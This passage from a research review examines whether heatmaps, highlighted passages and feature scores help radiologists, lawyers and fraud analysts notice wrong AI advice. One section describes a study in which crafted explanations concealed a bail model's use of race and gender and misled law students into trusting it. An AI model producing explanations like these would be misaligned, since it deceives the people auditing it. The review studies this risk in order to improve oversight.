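Explanations helped when they were as good or as bad as the advice they accompanied, and did harm otherwise. A heatmap can therefore help clinicians notice a wrong diagnosis only if the heatmap is also wrong.

The radiologists rated the explanations for clinical correctness, not faithfulness to the model. If a developer made the explanations more clinically correct without improving the diagnoses, the right answers would become more convincing, but the wrong answers would go from "revealing" to "misleading", and the people checking them would lose a warning sign. Training a network to produce tidier heatmaps could have this effect.

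Written explanations on their own led to significant overreliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation, possibly because a reader can compare the text with the heatmap. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung and the heatmap is bright at the top of the right, the reader can tell that something is wrong without knowing what the model computed.

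### The six radiologists in Milan

The strongest result in favour of heatmaps comes from a study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan and published in *European Radiology* in 2026. According to *AI can mislead radiologists*, a trade-press article in AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The advice was a grade on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Without telling the radiologists, the investigators made 30% of the grades wrong but believable by shifting them one step.

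Radiologists saw the advice before making a decision in half of these altered readings and after making one in the other half. In the second half, the investigators recorded whether the radiologist abandoned a correct first impression.

| When the wrong advice appeared | Followed it, advice only | Followed it, advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
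| After the radiologist's first decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Both kinds of error fell by roughly half in the heatmap phase. The odds of following wrong advice that came first fell by about 62% in the raw counts, and by a smaller but still clear 44% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between readers and cases. Accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with advice and heatmaps, so the radiologists were not simply rejecting all advice. The least experienced readers improved most, with their error rate falling from 41.7% to 20.0%. Even the most experienced still followed about one wrong grade in six.

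A fall this large would matter a great deal if the heatmaps caused it, but the order of the phases makes that uncertain. Everyone saw the heatmaps last, on mammograms they had already read twice. A month is long enough to forget many images, though perhaps not the difficult ones. Nearly a third of the grades in the previous phase were wrong, which may also have made the readers warier of the advice. A group that did the third phase without heatmaps would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice and wariness.

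The altered grades may also have made errors easier to notice than a model's own errors would be. Suppose the model correctly grades a mass as suspicious, its heatmap covers the mass, and the investigators then lower the grade by one step. If they leave the heatmap unchanged, the radiologist sees a reassuring grade beside a bright patch and has good reason to look again. When a model underrates a mass by itself, there may be no such mismatch, because the grade and the heatmap come from the same computation. AuntMinnieEurope does not report whether the investigators recomputed the heatmaps to fit the altered grades. If they did not, the study measured how well radiologists notice a mismatch that the investigators had created.

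Earlier evidence on heatmaps in mammography makes this result more surprising. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' box around the lesion only 41% of the time. Two related methods scored 30% and 35%. If the heatmaps in Milan were no more accurate, they can't have helped mainly by showing readers where the lesion was. They may have made readers pause. In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises treating a heatmap as a prompt to look again and never as reassurance, because it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

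Two other favourable results are weaker. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 lung scans without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 mistakes to one. The heatmaps were unusually well placed, with the hottest point on the tumour 91% of the time. But the assessment with heatmaps again came second, and a map that marks the tumour reveals the model's answer as well as explaining it.

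AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports on a study led by Susanne Gaube, in which internal medicine and emergency physicians read chest X-rays significantly better when the AI advice came with annotations on the image. Radiologists improved only slightly. This is good evidence that annotations help people who are less practised at reading X-rays, but it doesn't show that the physicians caught more wrong advice. As in Prinster's study, the whole improvement could come from cases where the advice was right.

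### What the heatmap adds to the prediction

In 2024, Jin and colleagues measured how much a heatmap adds to a model's prediction by having 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours called gliomas on 25 MRI scans. Ud Din and colleagues report that the neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap added 0.8 points, or about seven of the 875 readings, which was not statistically significant. When the heatmap led a neurosurgeon to change an answer, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

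Other comparisons had similar results. In a study by Natali and colleagues, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate when colour-coded maps accompanied the predictions. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, starting with a confidence score, then a map of the tumour's location, then a more elaborate map. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest display.

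In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) had four radiologists classify 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant. All the lesions were in BI-RADS category 4, which means suspicious enough for a biopsy, and the biopsies supplied the correct answers. The radiologists saw a heatmap before they saw the model's prediction and certainty, and could revise their answer at each step. The heatmap was made by covering parts of the image and recording how the model's output changed.

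| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image only | 75.0% |
| Image and heatmap | 75.3% |
| Image, heatmap, prediction and certainty | 77.8% |

The heatmap alone made no significant difference, and 55% of the changes it led to were wrong. With all three aids, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, which was barely significant. The model was right on about 73% of the lesions, so radiologists who copied it would have done worse than they did alone. They must therefore have chosen, to some extent, when to follow it. The study can't show what they based that choice on, because nobody saw the prediction without the heatmap.

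The clinicians said they changed their minds when the model was 70–80% certain and the heatmap looked plausible, which suggests that the heatmap had some influence. Three of the four valued it as a check on the model's quality. At first they found it unintuitive because it was brightest along the border between the lesion and the surrounding tissue, while they were looking for features such as asymmetry. They grew more comfortable with it during the study. Their accounts don't show that a plausible heatmap was a reliable sign that the model was right.

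### Where physicians look

A heatmap can only warn a clinician who looks at it. Nagendran and colleagues tracked physicians' eye movements while giving them safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, according to Ud Din and colleagues. If the explanations had been exposing bad advice, the physicians would probably have looked at them more closely.

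Wrong advice can also draw attention away from the image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers an experiment in which an AI system missed cancers. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The experiment compared AI with no AI and did not test heatmaps, but heatmaps are badly suited to catching this type of error. Grad-CAM marks evidence for a finding, so when a model overlooks a tumour, the map may not highlight the spot where the radiologist needs to look.

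Experiments on test cases may also be a poor guide to what happens in a busy hospital. In 2020 Carlile and colleagues put a model with Grad-CAM heatmaps into an emergency department, where 45 physicians used it on chest X-rays of patients who might have COVID-19 pneumonia. A review by Ud Din and colleagues reports that the model was accurate but that the physicians did not change their diagnoses. This is disappointing for the system as a whole but is little evidence about the heatmaps in particular, since physicians who ignore a prediction have no use for its explanation. But in another study in the review, Liu and colleagues used a model with explanations to grade narrowed neck arteries from ultrasound video at three centres, and diagnosis improved significantly.

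### Fifty-one studies, six of them on safety

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. Attribution maps appeared in 37 of them. The studies were mostly small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. They sorted the results by what each study measured.

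| What the study measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The row on diagnostic decisions is weaker support for explanations than it looks, because many of its studies compared clinicians who had both a model and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. The reviewers count the neurosurgeon study as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, even though nearly all of the gain came from the model's prediction. The total of 23 is therefore better evidence on whether AI assistance helps than on whether explanations do.

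The safety row covers the six studies that explicitly tested whether clinicians would accept wrong answers. The split overstates the support for heatmaps, because the two positive studies, both by Cabitza and colleagues, did not rely on them. One showed clinicians similar past cases, and the other gave them arguments for and against a diagnosis.

Of the remaining four studies, Natali's study of colour-coded maps found no effect and Rezaeian's study of tumour maps found harm. Bergomi and colleagues also had a negative result. Their ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even on deliberately misclassified cases, whichever explanation they saw. Gallée and colleagues had a mixed result. Their six participants became more confident in both right and wrong predictions when shown ratings of a lesion's attributes and typical examples.

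The review omits several of the largest experiments. It does not mention the studies by Jabbour, Prinster and Kayser, and the reviewers excluded Rezazade Mehrizi's because its explanations were handmade. They state that the field has no randomized controlled trials, but Jabbour's study is one. Adding the four studies would not strengthen the case for heatmaps, though Kayser's result would count as mixed. The Milan study came out after the reviewers' search ended.

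### Why the results differ

The five experiments that measured responses to wrong advice most directly differed in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Readers | Source of the explanation | Comparison with advice alone | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 | The biased models themselves | Yes, between randomly assigned groups | 2.3 points better, not significant |
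| Prinster and colleagues | 220 | A simulated assistant | None described | No clear difference between boxes and similar X-rays |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 92 | Made by hand | Yes | Little effect |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 | The model that made the error | Yes, in random order | Better with poor explanations, worse with good ones |
| Pesapane's Milan study | 6 | Grad-CAM, on a model whose advice the investigators altered | Yes, but heatmaps always came last | Wrong advice followed half as often |

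The source of the error probably matters most. A heatmap can expose a mistake only if it contains some sign of it. In Kayser's study, whether the heatmap contained such a sign varied from case to case, and so did the benefit. In Milan, the investigators may have added a sign to every altered case by changing the grade but not the heatmap. Jabbour's heatmaps also contained a sign, but clinicians had to infer from highlighted bones that the model was responding to age, which takes much more thought than noticing that a grade and a heatmap disagree.

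The order of the phases is the next most likely cause of the differing results. The Milan study and the lung-scan study report the largest benefits from heatmaps, but some of that benefit could have come from practice. Jabbour ruled this out by randomizing clinicians to see heatmaps or not, and Kayser by shuffling the order of the conditions for each participant.

Readers' skill may also matter, because a second look helps only if the reader can then find the right answer. The Milan radiologists were specialists and scored 86.2% unaided on the unaltered cases, while Jabbour's clinicians scored 73.0% on a harder mix of evidence. However, the least experienced Milan radiologists gained the most from the heatmap phase, although this may mean little with two readers in each experience group.

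Readers' initial trust also differed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues first showed 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The Milan readers followed wrong grades only about a third of the time, even without heatmaps. They may have trusted the advice less from the start, and so been more likely to reject it after seeing a heatmap.

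Part of the disagreement could also be chance. Jabbour's best estimate is that heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased model, but the interval extends to nearly two thirds. That would be roughly comparable with the halving in Milan, though the two studies used different measures. Jabbour's trial is the better guide to how heatmaps affect clinicians when the errors are the model's own, because it had far more clinicians, assigned them at random and used heatmaps from the models that made the errors. Repeating the Milan study with the phases in random order, and with a model's own mistakes instead of altered grades, would show how much of the improvement came from the heatmaps.

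## Do highlighted passages help lawyers judge a legal model?

Courts publish the reasons for their decisions, which gives lawyers a way to check a model that radiologists lack. If a program highlights the passages behind a model's prediction, a lawyer can compare them with the facts that mattered to the judges. Researchers have made this comparison several times and found a poor match. They have studied far less often whether highlights help lawyers notice a wrong prediction.

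### How rationale extraction works

Most attribution maps for text score each word. Rationale extraction goes further and selects the passages, called rationales, that are supposed to account for the model's prediction. With good rationales, the model should make much the same prediction from the passages alone (sufficiency), and its confidence should fall when they are removed from the text (comprehensiveness).

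Researchers measure both by running the model again on altered text. Let p(ŷ | x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted outcome ŷ after reading the full text x. Let p(ŷ | R) be the probability after reading only the passages R, and p(ŷ | x∖R) the probability after reading everything else. Then:

- Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R))
- Comprehensiveness = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖R))

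Higher is better for both. The scores also depend on how confident the model is when it has read nothing, so researchers rescale them using S₀, the sufficiency of a blank document:

- Normalized sufficiency = (Sufficiency − S₀) / (1 − S₀)
- Normalized comprehensiveness = Comprehensiveness / (1 − S₀)

Suppose a model gives "violation" a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.80 on the passages alone, 0.70 on the rest and 0.50 on a blank page. Sufficiency is 0.90 and S₀ is 0.60, so normalized sufficiency is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Comprehensiveness is 0.20, which normalizes to 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. The passages alone supply three quarters of the confidence the model gains from the text, and removing them takes away half of it.

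Nothing in these formulas refers to law. A list of dates would score perfectly if the model relied on dates.

### Ten human rights cases

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested two extraction methods on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model built for legal text, to predict whether the court had found a violation. It reached an F1 score of 0.77. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.)

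The first method, MaRC, learns a mask that sets how much of each word to keep. It adjusts the mask until the kept words preserve the prediction and the discarded words do not, while favouring short, unbroken passages. The second, ISR, scores the words in seven ways, including with LIME, the model's attention weights and random numbers. For each case, it chooses the candidate passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

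Two legal experts then worked on ten cases in which the court had found a violation. Five concerned the right to a fair trial, and five the right to respect for private and family life. Expert A, who knew the outcome of each case but not the court's reasoning, read the facts and marked the passages that supported the outcome. Expert B read the passages from Expert A, MaRC and ISR without the surrounding text, and judged whether each set as a whole supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that a violation had occurred.

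| Source of the passages | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | Cases where Expert B answered no to both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | – |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

Many of the extracted passages were fragments such as "stated that, based", or paragraph numbers joined to pieces of dates. Expert B wrote of ISR's passages from one Russian property case: "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all." Expert A had mostly chosen whole paragraphs that told the story in order. Expert B found Expert A's passages far more sufficient, although they contained less text than MaRC's passages (3,959 tokens, or word pieces, against 5,183).

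The study was small, with ten cases and one judge, but an earlier round supported the same conclusion. Several experts rated individual passages from five other cases and settled disagreements by majority vote. They found that 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome.

### How a passage can be faithful and legally useless

One explanation is that the model relies on cues with no legal relevance. If the court had often ruled against a particular country, the name of that country's capital would help to predict a violation. Highlights that accurately showed what the model used would then include the name, and a lawyer would rightly say that it is no reason to find a violation. The highlights would have revealed a real fault in the model.

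The extraction may also have shown only part of a good reason. Namazov and colleagues report that the highlights sometimes left out key terms just before or after them. A model may recognise a type of complaint from only a few words, while a lawyer needs to know who did what to whom. The model could therefore be using a relevant part of the case even if the highlighted fragment means nothing on its own.

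The passages also may not have been very faithful. The paper describes the faithfulness scores as strong, but ISR's sufficiency was barely above that of random scores. MaRC did much better, partly because it searches for passages with exactly the properties that the two formulas measure. In another test, the researchers removed the highest-ranked words from all the documents and retrained the model. ISR did better than MaRC on this test, and plain attention weights did best.

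Expert B's ratings are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. They do show that a lawyer who reads the highlights will usually not find a legal reason there, so the highlights can't justify a decision. The highlights are also of limited use for checking a single prediction. If most passages look bad, a lawyer can't use them to identify the wrong predictions, and the study did not compare correct predictions with mistaken ones.

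Legal knowledge helped more when the team applied it to the training data. A widely used earlier dataset had labelled 3,549 training cases as non-violations, but only 652 of them were. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning the court had never ruled on the substance of the complaint. A model trained on those labels would have learned partly to recognise inadmissible complaints. Finding this error required knowledge of the court's procedure but no access to a model's internals.

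### Comparing highlights with the court's own reasons

Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*. They trained LEGAL-BERT to predict whether each article of the European Convention on Human Rights was violated, claimed but not violated, or not claimed in each case. They scored each paragraph of the facts with Integrated Gradients and with contrastive explanations, which measure what made the model prefer its prediction to a particular alternative. They then checked whether the high-scoring paragraphs were the ones the judges had referred to in their ruling.

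The correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The highest was not statistically significant, and random scores reached 0.045 on the same group of cases.

In one child custody case, the model correctly predicted that the court would reject a father's claim that his trial had been unfair. The top paragraph in the contrastive explanation supported that outcome, because it recorded that a court had dismissed his request after he failed to submit documents. The second paragraph favoured the father, because it recorded that another party had refused to cooperate with supervised meetings between him and the child. The paragraph that Integrated Gradients scored highest also favoured him. All three paragraphs were relevant to the dispute, so a lawyer skimming the highlights might well have found them reasonable, but together they did not make an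 argument for the predicted outcome.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also altered the model's activations so that a simple classifier could no longer detect a given legal concept in them, and then measured how well the model still predicted outcomes. None of these alterations made a statistically significant difference, and the researchers conclude that the model is not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. The test is weaker evidence than their conclusion suggests. The largest reported fall in F1 was 0.26, a big change on a scale from 0 to 1, so the lack of significance does not show that the concepts had no effect. For many concepts, the classifier had also done badly before the alteration. This is consistent with the model having barely encoded them, but it also means there was little to remove.

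The model also recognised only 87 of the 842 claims that the court had rejected, so its predictions may not have been based on good reasons that an attribution method could find. The judges' references are an imperfect standard too. The paper cites earlier work in which legal experts agreed little about which passages explained an outcome.

### Can a language model replace the expert?

Because expert ratings are expensive (the ten-case study cost thousands of euros), Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace Expert B. They gave the same 30 sets of passages to Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2 and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

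Llama did best. Without examples, its kappa was 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71) on whether the passages were sufficient and 0.29 (95% interval including zero) on whether they supported the outcome. Gemma's agreement on support was below chance, at −0.23. Showing the models four of Expert B's answers on similar cases helped Gemma but made Llama worse.

All three models are at least two years old and much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so newer ones might do better. But even a model that reproduced Expert B's judgments perfectly would only make it easier to measure plausibility, which is whether the passages make legal sense. It would not show whether the passages were faithful.

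### What lawyers think of explanations

Other researchers have asked lawyers what they think of explanations. In *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, Górski and Ramakrishna (2021) applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to a model that classified legal texts and had legal professionals judge how accurate the explanations were. They also asked questions about what lawyers want from explainable systems, as a pilot for a larger study. Because such ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model, "accuracy" here means agreement with the lawyer.

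In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts in AI and law several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP scores. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and had mixed views on whether the explanations met the requirements of European data protection law.

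### Law students and an untrustworthy bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model that lawyers ought to reject and tested whether an explanation could make them accept it. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Its data covered about 32,000 defendants in US state courts, with 37 fields for each.

The researchers asked 47 law students which fields a bail model should use and which it should ignore. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender and left out the two fields the students most wanted. The model was correct about 83% of the time.

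Next they produced three explanations, each a simpler set of rules that imitated the model's predictions. An algorithm chose the rules to match the model as closely as possible while including or excluding particular fields. In the main test, 41 of the 47 students each saw either the model's real rules or one explanation, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

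| What the students saw | Race and gender shown | Jail terms and missed court dates shown | Predictions matching the model's | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four fields | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted fields | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

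The groups had only about ten students each, but a difference between 10% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The students' written reasons show that their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. Warning them that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes did not prevent the effect.

The misleading explanations matched the model's predictions almost perfectly because other fields can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can be perfect when two fields always have the same value. If the model uses the forbidden field and the explanation uses the permitted one, they agree on every case. Comparing predictions therefore can't reveal the substitution, but changing only the forbidden field and running the model again would.

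Nearly all the students rejected the model when they could see that it used race and gender, so they had the knowledge for a model-level audit and lacked only an accurate display of the fields it used. They may have found this easier than a real auditor would, because the researchers had already asked them which fields were unacceptable. The study also had no sound model for comparison, so it cannot show whether the students would have accepted one.

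The remaining six students used an interactive version that let them ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the tool helps only a user who thinks to ask about race.

### Do highlights help lawyers catch errors?

The bail study tested whether students would reject a bad model, but a lawyer at work more often has to check one output, such as a case summary. Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, studied this task at the information company Thomson Reuters, where legally trained editors correct machine-written summaries of the complaints that begin lawsuits. About 75% of the model's summaries needed only minor edits, compared with 88% of those written by editors.

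Two editors tried two kinds of highlights. One shaded words in the complaint by the model's attention to them, and the other marked sentences whose wording resembled the summary. The median time per case was 83 seconds with attention highlights and 148 seconds without highlights. The highlights based on similar wording saved almost no time. The editors also trusted the summaries more with the attention highlights, and one said this was so "even if it got it wrong".

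That trust rested partly on the editors' mistaken belief that the shading showed the model had looked at the whole case. The researchers had attention scores only for the first 4,800 tokens of each document and set the rest to zero, so nothing after that point could be highlighted. One editor felt sure that a summary was right to leave out injuries, because any that the complaint mentioned would have been highlighted, but this was not true of injuries described after the first 4,800 tokens.

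The editors reported that the highlighted text once helped one of them notice and correct a summary that described an insurance dispute as a car accident case. But Norkute and colleagues did not measure the quality of the edited summaries, so the editors could have saved time by reading better or by checking less.

In a later randomized study, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) gave 206 students from nine US law schools three complaints with machine-written summaries and asked questions about each. Some students also saw attention highlights. The researchers recorded every second which lines were on the screen and found no significant difference in how the two groups divided their time between parts of the document. In one complaint, students with highlights moved through the text at a steadier pace.

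Nielsen and colleagues take this as a sign that lawyers can use highlights without giving up their own judgment. It could equally mean that the students paid little attention to the highlights. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), a later paper also on 206 law students, reports that highlights cut the time for the task by 30% with no loss in the measured quality of the work. Neither result shows whether highlights help lawyers catch errors. In the 2023 study, editors had approved all the summaries in advance, so there were no bad ones to catch.

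The closest test of accuracy is an older study, *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021), which used attention weights to highlight case text for 61 people. The highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions.

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 has measured whether lawyers catch more of a model's errors when they see highlights or any other view of its internals. In the nearest recent study, which tested written explanations, Cohen and colleagues gave people questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with AI answers that were sometimes wrong. Participants recovered from 27.5% of the wrong answers when they saw only the prediction and from 47.5% when they also saw a language model's explanation. With the explanation, they also agreed with 89.2% of the correct answers, compared with 62.5% without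 it, so they had not simply become more sceptical. But the LSAT tests reasoning rather than knowledge of law, and a written explanation is a model's output rather than a view of its internals.

Lawyers and judges are already missing errors. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, describes a federal judge in New Jersey who withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. Highlights that linked each quotation to its source might make invented ones easier to spot, since they would have no source to link to.

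## Do feature scores help fraud analysts and caseworkers?

Fraud analysts and child-protection workers judge records rather than images or legal texts, so the attribution map they see is usually a short list of data fields, such as a shipping address or a child's age, each with a score. The most careful experiments on these lists come from one online retailer, where two research teams with some members in common tested the same three methods on the same task and reached different conclusions.

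### What the fraud analyst sees

The retailer's model gives every purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, the system automatically approves purchases that score below 500 (about 82%) and rejects those above 617 (about 3%). Analysts review most of the rest. They see the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the card's history, and decide whether the purchase should go through. The model's predictions are least certain for these purchases, so the score does not give analysts a recommendation they could simply follow or overrule.

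The explanation adds a box listing the six fields that contributed most to the score. Red fields pushed it towards fraud and green ones pushed it away from fraud. Besides LIME and SHAP, the researchers tested TreeInterpreter. It follows a purchase down each decision tree in the model and attributes the change in the prediction at each branch to the field used there.

SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter often produced different explanations for the same score. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed fields on average, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. The same field appeared in 89.7% of LIME's lists.

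### The first experiment

Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review 1,300 past purchases, about half of them fraudulent. The analysts first worked from the data alone, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and an explanation. The last column below is calculated from the study's error rates.

| What the analysts saw | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases blocked | Accuracy | Mean time | Accuracy if 15% were fraud |
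|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 35.9% | 15.7% | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 77.0% |
| Data and score | 25.0% | 19.6% | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 72.1% |
| With LIME | 27.0% | 10.1% | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 80.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 25.6% | 12.7% | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 78.1% |
| With SHAP | 31.1% | 12.0% | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 79.5% |

The score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about the same as a coin toss. The drop was significant only at the lenient threshold the researchers had chosen (p = 0.08, with a cut-off of 0.10). Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but none of their gains over the score alone was statistically significant.

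### What the second experiment changed

In a study released as a preprint in 2022 and published in 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test on the same retailer's data and model, again with three professional analysts. They made seven changes to bring the experiment closer to the analysts' daily work.

They began by restoring the real fraud rate, which is 15% among the purchases that analysts review. Analysts who expect about one fraud in seven will probably approve too many purchases from a sample that is half fraud. The rate also affects which condition looks best. If the analysts in the first experiment had made errors at the same rates on a sample with 15% fraud, LIME would have come first and data alone would have dropped from first to fourth.

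The second change was to replace the count of mistakes with percent dollar regret, the percentage of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. After consulting the analysts, the researchers set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the purchase price, to cover the lost goods, card-company penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times the price: 0.5 for the chance that the buyer won't pay another way, and 0.3 for a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases are worth three times this one. A legitimate sale that goes through is worth four times its price, including those future purchases.

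Suppose two analysts each review 100 purchases of $100, of which 15 are fraudulent.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, of 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Legitimate purchases blocked, of 85 | 17 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 85% |
| Cost of missed fraud | 6 × $300 = $1,800 | 10 × $300 = $3,000 |
| Cost of blocked purchases | 17 × $80 = $1,360 | 5 × $80 = $400 |
| Total cost | $3,160 | $3,400 |
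| Share of the possible $34,000 lost | 9.3% | 10.0% |

B is eight points more accurate but costs the retailer more, because one missed fraud costs almost as much as four blocked purchases. Approving every purchase would match B's accuracy and lose 13.2%.

The analysts could now also escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers counted escalated purchases as correct but added ten minutes to the decision time. They increased the sample from 200 or 300 purchases per condition to 500. They also asked the same questions about confidence in every condition and interviewed the analysts afterwards.

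The remaining change added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed fields picked at random, and the other listed true but irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the card number or the buyer's house number. If analysts did equally well with these, any benefit from a real explanation could not come from its content.

### No gain from real explanations

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Revenue lost | Mean time |
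|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random fields | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant details | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

This time the score improved accuracy significantly, but the revenue it saved was too small to distinguish from chance. Almost all the improvement came from blocking fewer legitimate purchases, a cheaper kind of mistake. The score also saved about 28 seconds per purchase. If the reported times include the ten-minute penalty, as the paper implies, about 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations rather than faster reading.

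None of the three explanation methods significantly changed accuracy or revenue compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the highest losses.

The researchers had to estimate the costs, so they repeated the comparison with many other values, including a missed fraud costing one to six times the purchase price. Revenue did not differ significantly between conditions under any combination of values.

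Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Analysts caught about 37 frauds with the score and 29 or 30 with each real explanation. That difference may be chance, but it gives no reason to expect that a larger study would show explanations helping analysts catch fraud.

The analysts were nevertheless more confident with LIME, giving the highest confidence rating to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they had the score alone, although they did not escalate significantly fewer purchases. When the explanations were fake, they rated the information as much worse, but their decisions were about as good. This suggests that the content of the real explanations had little influence on their decisions. It does not mean that the analysts failed an audit, because the fake explanations came with genuine scores, so it was sensible to ignore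 the explanations and still use the score.

In the interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another read and double-checked them. Analysts might skip some of this checking on a busy day, so the delay may be shorter in real work than in the experiment. Practice is unlikely to explain the delay, because the analysts saw explanations last, when practice should have made them fastest.

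### Simulated analysts

Recruiting professionals is expensive, so Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a cheaper method in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. They trained new models to simulate analysts. Each simulated analyst received the purchase data, the fraud score and one type of explanation, and learned from 1,000 purchases to predict which were fraudulent. The researchers then tested it on 500 other purchases, matched where possible to those the human analysts had reviewed.

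| Explanation | Revenue lost by the fraud model alone | By the simulated analyst | By the human analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score only) | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

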